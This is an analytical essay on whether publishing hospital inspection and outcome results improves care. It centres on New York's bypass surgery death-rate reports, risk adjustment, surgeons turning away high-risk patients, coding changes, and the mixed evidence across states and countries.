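# Public disclosure of inspection and audit results as a way to improve performance

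## What does publishing inspection results mean, and how could it cause improvement?

Public disclosure means making an identified organisation's inspection, audit or performance results available to anyone. Governments and independent bodies do this for hospitals, nursing homes, schools, factories and, more recently, AI developers, mostly in the hope that the organisations will improve. The first such disclosure for hospitals around Madison, Wisconsin, came in autumn 2001, when the Alliance, a cooperative through which large employers buy health care for their staff, published a report called QualityCounts. It rated 24 hospitals as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected on deaths and complications. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) describes how the report was inserted in the Madison newspaper, sent to employees' homes and handed out at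 libraries.

Expectant mothers might avoid a hospital on that list with a poor rating for childbirth. Its chief executive might order a review of the delivery ward, even if no mothers left. But the hospital might also turn away difficult pregnancies to protect its published score, which is called risk avoidance. Or it might record its patients as sicker than they were, a form of gaming, which means raising the score without raising the quality it stands for. It is also possible that nobody might respond at all. Similar worries arose in the nineteenth century, when Florence Nightingale published hospital death rates. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) recounts that the debate that followed covered bad data, unfair comparisons and hospitals that avoided high-risk patients for fear of exposure.

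### What gets published, and who collects it

"Results" can mean at least four different things, and they differ in who gathers the information.

- An inspector's findings are a judgement that a trained visitor reaches. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, sends its own inspectors to hospitals, care homes and doctors' practices and publishes their reports.
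- Measured outcomes are counts of what happened to the people an organisation served, such as deaths or readmissions. A government department usually compiles them from records that exist for other reasons as well.
- Self-reported data are figures that the rated organisation supplies about itself. A factory's estimate of its own emissions is one example, and an AI developer's account of its own safety tests is another.
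- A composite rating boils many measures down to one grade. From 2001 to 2005 England gave organisations in the National Health Service between zero and three stars, based on a few "key targets" and a longer scorecard of other indicators. Whoever compiles a composite may collect nothing new, but does decide what counts and how much.

The categories overlap. New York State's published death rates after heart surgery, for example, combine measured outcomes with audited self-reports. The state takes deaths after discharge from official death records, but the hospitals' own surgery departments record how ill each patient was beforehand, using about 40 characteristics, and the published rate also depends on those entries. To check them, the state looks for odd reporting patterns, compares the entries with its other databases and reads a sample of medical records.

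### The selection pathway and the change pathway

*Connections between quality measurement and improvement* (Berwick, James and Coye, 2003) distinguishes two ways measurement can lead to better care, and much of the health literature starts from this distinction.

In the selection pathway, patients, or people who choose on their behalf, compare providers and go to the better ones. Average care can improve this way even if no hospital changes anything. If two hospitals each treat 1,000 similar patients, and 1 percent die at one and 3 percent at the other, 40 people die in total. If 500 patients switch to the safer hospital and both death rates stay the same, the total falls to 30.

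In the change pathway, the rated organisation uses the results to find out what it does badly and then does it differently, which can happen without any patients switching providers.

Berwick and colleagues called the two pathways linked. The usual link is market share, because a hospital that loses patients, or fears it will, has a reason to change. Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, include this link in their definition of selection, in which users choose good providers and the others improve in response. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a hospital that improves after publication may have reacted to losing patients, to the prospect of losing them, or to neither. Only data on where the patients went can help distinguish these explanations.

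Both pathways can fail even when the measurements are good. Berwick and colleagues argued that people often lack the skill, knowledge or motivation to use the data in the selection pathway, and that organisations often lack the capacity to lead improvement in the change pathway. Their paper was conceptual and did not test these claims, but the Madison hospitals show the kind of obstacle they meant. More than 85 percent of doctors in the Alliance's area belonged to groups that practised at only one hospital, so a patient who read the newspaper and wanted to change hospitals would often have had to change doctors too.

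### Why would an organisation bother to change?

The change pathway as stated leaves out why providers would improve, and whether publication is needed depends on that motive. If professional pride is enough to make hospital staff fix a problem once they know about it, sending them the results privately should work as well as publishing them. As Bevan and Hamblin read it, the pathway assumes that providers are "knights", people who act out of altruism and professionalism, so nobody outside the organisation needs to see the figures.

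They also include a third pathway, reputation, as do Prang and colleagues. Here managers act because the public can see that they did badly. It is not obvious that this is a separate pathway. A hospital that reorganises its delivery ward out of embarrassment has still changed its own work, so it seems simpler to treat reputation as one reason for taking the change pathway, alongside professional pride and fear of losing patients. The difference between these reasons matters for disclosure because embarrassment, unlike pride, requires an audience.

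A bad reputation can harm a hospital even if no patients leave. Hibbard and colleagues point out that such a hospital may have trouble recruiting and keeping doctors and nurses. It may also lose patients later, through decisions by patients, purchasers or referring doctors, so over a long enough period the effects of reputation and market share become hard to separate.

*CQC’s impact on the quality of care* (Boyd, Moralee and Ferguson, 2020) uses a list of eight ways in which a regulator can bring about improvement, taken from an earlier evaluation, The King’s Fund's *Impact of the Care Quality Commission on provider performance*. Several of the eight would work even if results were never published. For example, a care home might tidy up before the inspector arrives, or obey a warning notice afterwards. These are effects of inspection and enforcement, and an evaluation that credits them to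 publication overstates what publication achieves.

Other routes to improvement depend on publication, or at least gain from it. Purchasers, journalists and patient groups can act on what they read. In one of Boyd and colleagues' examples, a local patients' body decides to focus its visit to a provider on problems from a CQC report. In another, a provider reads the reports on nearby organisations rated "outstanding" and visits two of them to learn from them. This last route works by naming good performers and involves no shame.

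Governments and funders also read the results and can attach consequences to them. Under England's star ratings, the chief executive of a zero-star organisation risked dismissal, while a three-star organisation gained more freedom from central control. If a hospital improves under such a scheme, the cause might be the publicity or the threat of dismissal. Investors can also put pressure on a listed company by selling its shares.

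### Risk adjustment

All these routes can mislead if the published figure ranks organisations wrongly, as a raw death rate often does. A hospital that accepts sicker patients will have a higher death rate than others even if its surgeons are just as good. Risk adjustment corrects an outcome measure for how ill the patients were or how difficult their cases were at the start.

The method in New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) is typical. Statisticians use the records of past patients to estimate how much each risk factor, such as age or kidney failure, raises the chance of death. That gives every patient a predicted probability of dying. The sum of these probabilities across a hospital's patients is its expected number of deaths, meaning the number it would have had if it performed exactly as well as the state as a whole. Then:

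risk-adjusted death rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × average death rate

Two New York hospitals changed places under this formula in the 2015 figures for coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked heart artery. The statewide death rate for the surgery was 1.56 percent.

| | Maimonides Medical Center | Buffalo General Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 255 | 474 |
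| Observed deaths | 8 | 10 |
| Raw death rate | 3.14% | 2.11% |
| Expected death rate | 2.28% | 1.25% |
| Expected deaths | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 1.38 | 1.69 |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 2.14% | 2.62% |

Maimonides had a much higher raw death rate than Buffalo General, but a lower one after adjustment for how sick the patients were. Its patients were so much sicker that the model predicted almost as many deaths among its 255 as among Buffalo General's 474.

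These figures do not show that Maimonides was safer than Buffalo General. The state also publishes 95 percent confidence intervals, which allow for chance, and they run from 0.92 to 4.22 percent for Maimonides and from 1.26 to 4.82 percent for Buffalo General. The two ranges mostly overlap and both include the state average, but a league table would still rank one hospital above the other.

The formula can also correct only for what hospitals record. If a hospital records more illness in its patients, its expected deaths rise and its adjusted rate falls, even though the number of deaths is the same. The department lists coding differences as one reason the adjusted rate may misstate quality, and it requires hospitals to correct serious coding problems when it finds them.

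### Why a fall in deaths after publication proves little

If deaths from surgery fall after a state starts publishing death rates, publication may not be the cause. Deaths may already have been falling because surgical technique improves everywhere, and rates also drift for unknown reasons. New York's death rate for bypass surgery rose from 1.22 percent in 2014 to 1.56 percent in 2015, when the state had been publishing such figures for more than twenty years. Few people would attribute that rise to publication, and a fall over the same period would have called for the same caution.

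Regression to the mean is a subtler problem. An extreme result usually reflects both performance and luck, and the luck tends not to repeat. Upstate, one of New York's university hospitals, did only 31 bypass operations in 2015 and lost one patient. Its adjusted death rate was 4.75 percent, three times the state average. If each patient faced only the risk that the state's model predicted, 1.06 percent on average, there is about a 72 percent chance that none of the next 31 would die. The adjusted rate would then fall to zero even if the hospital had changed nothing. Any list of the worst performers includes some that were just unlucky, so the group will tend to look better next time. This complicates research on disclosure, because the worst performers are also the ones that publication should push hardest to improve.

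Another possible cause of improvement is private feedback, which usually accompanies publication. New York gives hospitals and surgeons data on their own outcomes. A committee of mostly heart specialists advises the department on which hospitals may need attention, and its members have visited some of them and recommended that they bring in outside consultants. Even if one could show that the programme as a whole saved lives, it might have done so without any publicity.

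Difference-in-differences is the standard method for separating a policy's effect from existing trends. It compares the change over time where the policy applied with the change where it did not. Suppose the death rate falls from 4.0 to 3.0 percent in a state that begins to publish, and from 4.2 to 3.6 percent in neighbouring states that do not. The rate fell by 1.0 percentage point with publication and 0.6 without, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 0.4 points. This estimate is sound only if the publishing state's rate would have fallen by the same amount as its neighbours' without publication. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the states' rates moved in parallel in earlier years.

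Difference-in-differences handles regression to the mean less reliably. If a state began publishing because it had just had an unusually bad year, chance alone would produce a larger fall there than in a neighboring state. A better comparison is between poor performers whose results were published and equally poor performers whose results were not. If feedback and publication start together, the method can measure only their combined effect.

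Separating the effect of publicity from that of feedback requires some organisations to receive the feedback without the publicity. Hibbard and colleagues arranged this in Wisconsin, where the public QualityCounts report covered 24 hospitals. They randomly assigned the state's 98 other general hospitals to receive either a confidential report on their own performance or no report. Comparing the confidential-report group with the no-report group estimates the effect of feedback, and comparing the public-report group with the confidential-report group estimates what publication adds. They also looked separately at the hospitals in each group that had started out worse than expected, because regression to the mean should have improved their scores about equally in all three groups.

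A crucial weakness of the design is that the 24 public hospitals were placed in the public group by location rather than at random. They too received a more detailed report on their own results. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between the groups in size or earlier performance, but this is only partly reassuring because the final analysis included just 115 hospitals. In New York, every hospital that does the surgery gets both the private figures and the publicity, so researchers there have had to use other states for comparison.

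## Did New York's heart surgery reports save lives or turn away the sickest patients?

The bypass figures for Maimonides and Buffalo General come from New York's Cardiac Surgery Reporting System, probably the most studied scheme for publishing death rates. Supporters of publication point out that deaths after bypass surgery fell steeply in the scheme's first years. Critics reply that surgeons achieved part of the fall by refusing the patients most likely to die. Both could be true, and much of the research since has tried to work out how much of the fall came from better care and how much from turning patients away.

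### What New York published, and when

Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State* traces the system to a state health commissioner who noticed wide differences between hospitals in deaths and complications after heart surgery. In 1989, the health department began collecting each bypass patient's risk factors and calculating every hospital's risk-adjusted death rate to find out whether sicker patients explained the differences. The department flags a hospital as an outlier only if the 95 percent confidence interval around its rate lies entirely above or below the state average. In 2015, the intervals for Maimonides and Buffalo General both included the average, so neither was flagged.

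The department originally planned to publish less than it does now. In 1990 it gave the first results to the *New York Times* with the hospitals identified by number, and their names came out the next day. The newspaper *Newsday* then sued the state for figures on individual providers. According to *Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Volume*, the two sides compromised, and the state passed a law specifying which hospital and surgeon data it would disclose. Surgeons' results began to appear in 1992. California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania later passed similar laws.

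The department began collecting and circulating figures in 1989, but patients could not look up a particular hospital until the end of 1990 or a particular surgeon until 1992. Publicity cannot explain an improvement that came before it, unless hospitals expected the figures to be published.

### The 41 percent fall

In *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (1994), Hannan and his co-authors followed all 57,187 people who had a bypass and no other heart operation at the state's 30 heart surgery hospitals from 1989 through 1992. The share who died in hospital fell by about a fifth, from 3.52 to 2.78 percent, and the risk-adjusted rate fell by 41 percent, from 4.17 to 2.45 percent. Hannan and his co-authors believed the programme had played a significant role.

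The adjusted death rate fell twice as much as the raw rate because patients in 1992 were recorded as much sicker than those in 1989. Dividing a year's published raw rate by its adjusted rate gives an estimate of that year's expected risk relative to the average for the whole period. This was 0.84 in 1989 and 1.13 in 1992, so recorded risk rose by about a third in three years.

Green and Wintfeld, in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995), claimed that recorded risk factors had risen because hospitals changed how they coded their patients. Hospitals could have produced this pattern without cheating, by filling in the state's forms carelessly at first and more carefully once the forms mattered. The improvement was 41 percent if patients became as much sicker between 1989 and 1992 as the forms indicate, but only the raw 21 percent if they became no sicker.

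Hannan and his co-authors checked their model and found that predicted deaths matched actual deaths at all ten levels of severity. But a model that fits four years of pooled data can pass this test even if the same code described a sicker patient in 1989 than in 1992.

They also divided providers into three groups by their initial death rates. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a review of 27 studies by Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues (2016), reports that the adjusted rate fell from 7.12 to 2.77 percent in the worst group, from 4.24 to 2.51 percent in the middle group and from 2.72 to 2.19 percent in the best. Regression to the mean could explain some of the worst group's gain, but it would have raised the best group's rate, which also fell. Something other than luck was therefore lowering the recorded rate across the state, whether the reports, better surgical technique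 or more generous coding.

Another weakness is that the study counted only deaths in hospital, which a hospital can reduce by discharging dying patients sooner. Something like this may have happened in Cleveland, where a local scheme published hospital death rates in the 1990s. In-hospital deaths fell for most conditions, but deaths soon after discharge rose. By 2014, New York had widened its definition to cover deaths from any cause within 30 days of surgery or during the hospital stay, whichever was longer, according to *Association Between Cardiac Surgeons' Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes*.

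### What happened in states that published nothing

Massachusetts had no statewide reporting of surgical outcomes in the early 1990s, and deaths after bypass surgery fell there too. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) covered all 12 hospitals in the state that did heart surgery, apart from one for veterans. The raw death rate fell from 4.7 percent in 1990 to 3.5 percent in 1992 and 3.3 percent in 1994.

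Peterson and colleagues (1998) compared New York with the rest of the country. They used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, and counted deaths within 30 days of surgery, so discharging patients early could not lower the death count.

| | Period | Fall in raw death rate | Fall in risk-adjusted death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, all ages (Hannan) | 1989–1992 | 21% | 41% |
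| Massachusetts, all ages (Ghali and colleagues) | 1990–1992 | 26% | 35% |
| Massachusetts, all ages (Ghali and colleagues) | 1990–1994 | 30% | 42% |
| New York, Medicare patients (Peterson and colleagues) | 1987–1992 | 33% | 10.3% a year |
| Rest of the US, Medicare patients (Peterson and colleagues)* | 1987–1992 | 19% | 5.8% a year |

*The raw figure is for the whole country.

The fall in New York's death rate is not, on its own, evidence that publication works, because nearby Massachusetts matched it without publishing. But Massachusetts started from a higher death rate, so it had more room to improve. Ghali and colleagues also had to adjust for risk using administrative records, which contain less clinical detail than New York's forms.

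Peterson and colleagues nevertheless found that New York did much better than the average state. By 1992 it had the lowest risk-adjusted bypass death rate of any state, according to *CARDIAC CARE*, California Healthline's news summary of their paper. Their findings and those of Ghali and colleagues can both be right if states without reports varied a lot, with Massachusetts among the fastest to improve. But they conflict on how New York compared with the country, because Ghali and colleagues found that raw Medicare death rates followed generally similar trends in New York, Massachusetts and the nation as a whole. The two teams used different years, which may explain some of the disagreement.

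I would put more weight on the national comparison, since one neighbouring state could easily be unusual. The national comparison shows that New York improved faster than elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the reports were the reason, because New York could be unusual too and some of the period covered was before the reports were published.

Ontario is a rare case where the effects of publicity and feedback can be separated, because the province introduced them at different times. Guru and colleagues (2006), whose results Campanella and colleagues summarise, found that risk-adjusted deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 29 percent between the years with no reporting (1991–1993) and the years when hospitals received confidential reports (1994–1998). In-hospital deaths also fell faster in Ontario than in the rest of Canada during the confidential period. Deaths did not fall any further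 when the province made the reports public in 1999, perhaps because hospitals had already made the easy improvements. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that publicity was what reduced deaths in New York, where hospitals received feedback and publicity almost together.

### Counting the patients who never had surgery

All the studies above count deaths among people who had the operation. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues argued that this measure can make a harmful policy look successful.

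Refusing high-risk patients can lower the death rate after surgery while raising total deaths. Suppose 100 people need a bypass, and the risk of dying after surgery is 2 percent for 80 of them and 10 percent for the other 20. If surgeons operate on everyone, about 3.6 people die, a rate of 3.6 percent. If surgeons refuse ten of the high-risk patients, about 2.6 of the remaining 90 die, or 2.9 percent. But if the refused patients face a 20 percent risk of death without surgery, about two of them also die, bringing total deaths to 4.6.

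Good risk adjustment ought to remove the incentive to do this, because a surgeon who refuses sick patients also has a lower expected number of deaths. Dranove and colleagues gave several reasons why the incentive may survive:

- Surgeons know things about a patient that the state's form does not record, so they can turn away people who are sicker than they look on paper.
- Skill probably matters less when the patient is fairly healthy. A poor surgeon who operates only on healthy patients becomes hard to tell apart from a good one.
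- Even a fair model leaves a lot to chance, and outcomes are least predictable for the sickest. A surgeon who fears one disastrous year more than they value one excellent year will avoid such patients.

Dranove and colleagues studied everyone on Medicare who was admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Heart attacks are emergencies, and patients are nearly always admitted to the hospital where they first arrive, so surgeons could not change who was in this group by turning patients away. Many of these patients also go on to have heart surgery. In 1994, about 16 percent of elderly heart attack patients had a bypass within a year. The data covered about 1.77 million patients from 1987 to 1994. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare New York and Pennsylvania, which had begun to publish surgery reports, with the other states.

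They measured how ill patients were by their hospital spending and days in hospital during the year before admission. This measure is crude, but surgeons cannot alter it to improve their scores.

On this measure, bypass patients became a healthier group in New York and Pennsylvania, the two states that published reports. Their average prior-year spending fell by 7 percent between 1990 and 1994, compared with 1.6 percent in Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey and almost no change across the other states as a whole. But heart attack patients' prior-year spending rose by 8 or 9 percent everywhere. After adjustment for hospital characteristics, the illness of bypass patients in the two publishing states fell by about 4 to 5 percent relative to other states.

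New York's own forms show bypass patients becoming much sicker as a group, while hospital records from before the surgery show them becoming healthier. The two sources are only loosely comparable, because the forms cover patients of all ages in New York up to 1992 and the hospital records cover elderly patients in two states up to 1994. Also, someone can have severe heart disease without having been in hospital the year before. Still, the conflict gives some support to Green and Wintfeld's charge about coding.

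Dranove and colleagues also found a benefit. After publication, the heart attack patients within each hospital became more alike in how ill they had been, and teaching hospitals took on sicker ones. Average prior spending by heart attack patients at teaching hospitals rose roughly 15 percent relative to other hospitals. If teaching hospitals are better at difficult cases, this roughly matches the selection pathway, in which the patients with the most to gain go to better hospitals.

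The effects on treatment and health were less encouraging. The table compares heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, about 29 percent, with those who had not. It includes angioplasty, in which a doctor uses a balloon on a thin tube to widen a blocked artery. The ranges come from assuming that New York's reports began to have an effect in either 1991 or 1993.

| Effect of publication within one year of a heart attack (percentage points) | Not in hospital the year before | In hospital the year before |
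|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | +0.8 to +1.4 | about 0 |
| Had angioplasty | −1.0 to −1.7 (could be chance) | −1.5 to −1.7 |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Returned with another heart attack | −0.1 to −0.2 (could be chance) | +0.4 |
| Died | +0.1 to +0.4 (could be chance) | +0.4 to +0.8 (reliable in one version only) |

Healthier patients had more bypass surgery but gained little from it, while sicker patients had less angioplasty and fared worse. Both groups also waited longer for treatment. Hospital spending in the year after a heart attack rose by about 4 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the two states only with their neighbours. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

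They then repeated the analysis on people who had undergone bypass surgery, as earlier researchers had done. This time, they estimated that the reports reduced the share of patients who died within a year by about one percentage point. I find this the most persuasive part of the paper because it reproduces the earlier finding of fewer deaths in New York and suggests that the decline appeared because healthier people were having the operation.

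The evidence that the reports harmed patients is weaker than the evidence that the good news was misleading. The estimated rise in deaths among all heart attack patients was 0.45 percentage points on a base of 33 percent, and could well be chance. The increase in heart failure among sicker patients is clearer evidence of harm, but at 2.1 points it seems rather large for the change in treatment. In the national comparison, these patients were about as likely as before to have a bypass and at most 1.7 points less likely to have angioplasty. Even if every missing angioplasty had led to a heart failure admission, that would not account for the whole increase. Delays in treatment or unmeasured changes in care would have to explain the rest. Dranove and colleagues called the effect "large but plausible" and also suspected unmeasured changes.

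Because the study had only two publishing states, New York and Pennsylvania, anything else that changed there in those years could distort the result. The main findings on bypass surgery and on heart failure among sicker patients held when the researchers compared the two states only with their neighbours, and when they allowed for a separate trend in the publishing states.

They also cautioned that their data covered at most the first four years of publication, which is too short for weak surgeons to leave and others to improve. The surgeons with the highest death rates did later leave practice more often than their colleagues, according to *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system*. *Competition and the Impact of Online Hospital Report Cards* (Chou and colleagues, 2014) found that after Pennsylvania put its bypass reports online in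 1998, hospitals in more competitive markets spent more per patient and had fewer deaths among the severely ill. These are the patients who seemed to do worst in the early years, so the short-run harm may not have lasted.

Dranove and colleagues blamed the design of the reports as well as publication itself. New York and Pennsylvania reported on everyone who had an operation, which a surgeon can decline to perform. If a report covers everyone with an illness, a hospital gains less by refusing treatment, because the patient is counted either way. California and Wisconsin published reports of this kind, and the researchers found no robust evidence that surgery there had shifted towards healthier patients. This supports the idea that design mattered but doesn't prove it, because those reports also used cruder data and may have attracted less attention.

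### Did doctors really refuse patients?

Dranove and colleagues cite a survey by Schneider and Epstein (1996), in which 63 percent of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Fifty-nine percent of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients.

*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that asked New York surgeons about two patients facing equally dangerous operations. One needed a bypass, and the other needed repair of a torn aorta, the body's main artery. The state published results for bypasses but not for aortic repairs. Two-thirds of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. This comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity, but a torn aorta usually kills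 quickly without surgery, so surgeons might be more willing to operate on it anyway.

It is hard to know how much to trust these answers. Surgeons who dislike the reports have a motive to exaggerate the damage, but some may have kept quiet about turning away people who needed an operation because admitting it is unflattering.

One way to test the claim is to see whether patients left the state. *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes* recounts a review which reported that substantial numbers of New Yorkers had been transferred to the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio for surgery. Peterson and colleagues then found no evidence in Medicare data that high-risk New Yorkers had been forced to seek surgery elsewhere or that their access to it had declined. I think the Medicare data are better suited to the question because they also include elderly patients who stayed in New York. The Cleveland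 Clinic sees only the patients who come to it, and as a famous referral hospital it attracts difficult cases from many places. But Peterson's data end in 1992, just as surgeons' individual results were coming out, and neither source settles what happened afterwards.

The evidence on angioplasty is better because researchers could compare states that published results with states that didn't over a longer period. New York began publishing in 1995 and Massachusetts in 2003.

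Moscucci and colleagues (2005) compared patients treated between 1998 and 2000 in New York and in Michigan, which did not require results to be published. In New York 0.83 percent died in hospital, against 1.54 percent in Michigan. The difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, because New York's doctors were treating healthier people. The study has no data from before New York began publishing results, so its doctors may always have treated healthier patients.

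Joynt and colleagues (2012) could make that comparison for Massachusetts because their data on Medicare patients with heart attacks from 2002 to 2010 included people who received no angioplasty. Before publication, 40.6 percent of heart attack patients in Massachusetts had angioplasty, compared with 41.8 percent in states that did not publish results. Afterwards, the figures were 41.1 and 45.6 percent. The Massachusetts rate hardly changed, but it ended up about 3.3 percentage points lower than expected from the trend in other states (the difference-in-differences).

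Overall deaths after a heart attack were no different in publishing and non-publishing states. Doctors in publishing states may have skipped procedures that would have done little good, or they may have denied useful treatment to a few very sick people, too few to affect the average. The first explanation is less convincing because the gap in treatment was widest among the most severe cases, including people whose hearts had stopped.

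Public shaming may have increased the caution further. McCabe and colleagues (2013) found that once Massachusetts had publicly named certain hospitals as having too many deaths after angioplasty, the predicted risk of death among those hospitals' angioplasty patients fell by 18 percent relative to other hospitals. A named hospital might have good reasons to send its hardest cases elsewhere while it fixed its problems, but a fall in its death rate would then not show that it had fixed them.

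### When New York stopped counting the sickest patients

In cardiogenic shock, the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood to the body. It often follows a heart attack, and around four in ten patients die even in hospital. Urgent angioplasty can save some of them, but a doctor who attempts it runs a high risk of adding a death to their published record.

New York became the first state to leave heart attack patients in shock out of its published angioplasty results. This came close to reversing the original experiment for one group of patients, while the state kept reporting on the rest. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* (Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues, 2019) summarises a study of these patients from 2002 to 2012, which found that more of them received angioplasty and fewer died after the change.

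If doctors treated these patients more often once the published figures excluded their deaths, the figures had probably discouraged treatment before. This is the best evidence that patients died because doctors avoided risky cases, but emergency heart care was also improving for other reasons, which may explain some of the fall in deaths.

The exclusion did not completely solve the problem, since doctors in New York still used angioplasty for shock less often than doctors in states that did not publish results. Singh and colleagues suggest that doctors may not have trusted the exclusion, because a reviewer could later decide that a patient's shock had not been severe enough to qualify, and the death would then count. An exclusion also gives doctors a reason to label borderline patients as being in shock, since this removes likely deaths from the figures.

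Singh and colleagues studied the use of pumps and other machines that support a failing heart. Patients in shock had about half the odds of receiving this support in New York and Massachusetts as in five nearby states, and higher odds of dying. But among those whose shock followed a heart attack, deaths were no higher. The study also compares the states in only one period, with no data from before public reporting began, so I would not read much into the overall difference in deaths.

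### Britain found little sign of avoidance

British doctors do not seem to have reacted in the same way. When the professional society for Britain's heart surgeons first published individual results, it said only whether each surgeon met a standard and gave no exact death rates. The standard's limits were set at 99.99 percent confidence, which allowed for almost any bad luck. The *Guardian* then obtained surgeons' actual figures under the Freedom of Information Act and printed them, according to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*.

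Results for individual angioplasty doctors followed in 2012. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) describes their group's study of more than 120,000 angioplasty patients in London between 2005 and 2015. Over those years patients became older and more likely to arrive in shock or after a cardiac arrest, whereas widespread avoidance of the sickest patients should have had the opposite effect. Deaths within 30 days had been rising before publication and fell by 35 percent afterwards.

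The 35 percent is no better established than Hannan's 41 percent. The study had no comparison group outside the scheme, and it covered only people who received angioplasty, so it could have missed patients whom doctors refused. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with doctors avoiding the sickest patients on a large scale. Kelham and colleagues suggest that doctors in the National Health Service may feel less pressure because their patients have less choice of doctor, but they concede that emergency patients in America rarely choose their doctor either. My guess is that the difference comes partly from what doctors fear will happen after a bad figure, but none of these studies tested that.

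### What the pooled evidence can support

Campanella and colleagues counted 22 studies of the effect of publication on deaths, 19 of which concerned heart patients. Twelve found fewer deaths, two had mixed results, seven found no significant effect and one, by Dranove and colleagues, found harm. Across the ten studies with enough data to combine, the risk of death was 15 percent lower with publication (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 21 percent).

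The average hides wide disagreement among the ten estimates. About 99 percent of the variation between them was due to something other than chance, so they were probably not measuring one common effect. The reviewers also rated the evidence as low quality.

The count of twelve favourable studies also overstates the evidence. Five of them cover the same New York programme in overlapping years. One of these mainly tested whether New York's ratings could predict a patient's later chance of dying, rather than whether the ratings reduced deaths. The reviewers also counted Ontario as favourable, although deaths there fell while reporting was confidential, not after results were published.

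Whether a study had a comparison group matters most. The table below sorts the 22 studies using the reviewers' descriptions, except for the study by Dranove and colleagues, which is moved to the second row because it did compare states.

| Type of study | Number of studies | Found fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospitals before and after publication | 12 | 9 |
| Places or hospitals compared with others over the same period | 10 | 3 |

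The numbers are small, and the comparisons have flaws too. For instance, two of the ten tested a scheme that also paid hospitals bonuses. But the pattern is what we would expect if deaths were falling everywhere and the simpler studies attributed the decline to publication.

Studies of the same programme also reached different conclusions. An early study of the Cleveland scheme found falling death rates and counted as a success. A later one compared Cleveland with the rest of Ohio and found that deaths had declined just as fast elsewhere. One study of Hospital Compare, Medicare's national website, found that deaths after heart attacks fell once the site began. Another allowed for the existing trend and found no further improvement for heart attacks or pneumonia, and only a modest one for heart failure.

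Studies from Asia also fit this pattern. Publication may well change how hospitals treat patients without changing how many survive. In Japan, *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care for patients with acute myocardial infarction* matched 135 hospitals that joined a government reporting project with 135 that did not, and found no significant difference in how their heart attack deaths changed. In South Korea, *Public Reporting on the Quality of Care in Patients with Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that after reporting began, more patients had their blocked arteries reopened in time. Deaths did not change for the type of heart attack in which an artery is usually completely blocked, but fell for the other main type.

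Leivaditis and colleagues are more positive in an August 2026 review, concluding that public reporting in heart surgery has brought "modest but meaningful improvements" in outcomes. They also call risk avoidance the most consistently documented unintended effect. Their narrative review has no formal assessment of bias, and its main evidence for fewer deaths is Hannan's before-and-after result from New York, so it does little to resolve the problem of missing comparisons.

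The claim that New York's reports cut bypass deaths by 41 percent is therefore unsound, because that figure also reflects everything else that changed in those years, including the coding. It is more defensible to say that deaths among New York's bypass patients fell faster than the national average, and that the programme as a whole, including its private feedback, probably contributed. How much publicity added is unknown, and in Ontario it seems to have added nothing. It is also unclear whether the reports made people with heart disease, including those whom surgeons refused, any more likely to survive.

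## Do the public or the rated organisations act on published results?

Pennsylvania meant its bypass surgery ratings for patients and called the booklet a *Consumer Guide*. For *Use of Public Performance Reports*, Schneider and Epstein (1998) telephoned 474 people who had had a bypass in the previous year at one of four hospitals in the state. Only 56 of them, or 12 percent, had known about the guide before their operation. Eleven said its ratings had a moderate or major influence on their choice, but only four of those eleven, less than 1 percent of everyone interviewed, could correctly state the rating of their hospital or surgeon.

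Fifty-eight percent of the patients said they would probably or definitely change surgeons if they learned that theirs had a higher death rate than expected. But many had little time to decide and knew of no other hospital within a reasonable distance. The guide may also have been hard to find. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, notes that Pennsylvania's reports were probably not widely distributed until May 1998, two years after the survey.

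Wisconsin is a better test because the QualityCounts report came with the newspaper. But when Hibbard and colleagues surveyed a new sample of local residents soon afterwards, only 24 percent had seen or heard about it. Of those people, 4 percent had used it to choose or recommend a hospital, and this rose to 10 percent over the next two years. Almost half discussed it with other people during those two years, though hardly any raised it with their doctor.

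### Did patients go to better hospitals?

A published rating can change where patients go even if they never read it, because the cardiologists who refer them might read it. Data on where patients had their operations reflect both patients' choices and cardiologists' referrals.

Mukamel and Mushlin found in 1998 that New York surgeons with better published results gained market share, but they did not account for other influences, such as how far patients lived from each hospital. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues accounted for such influences in *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities* (2004), which studied 13,078 Medicare patients who had a bypass in 1991 or 1992. The first death rates for individual surgeons were published on 18 December 1991, so nearly all of the 1991 patients chose their surgeons before the rates were available.

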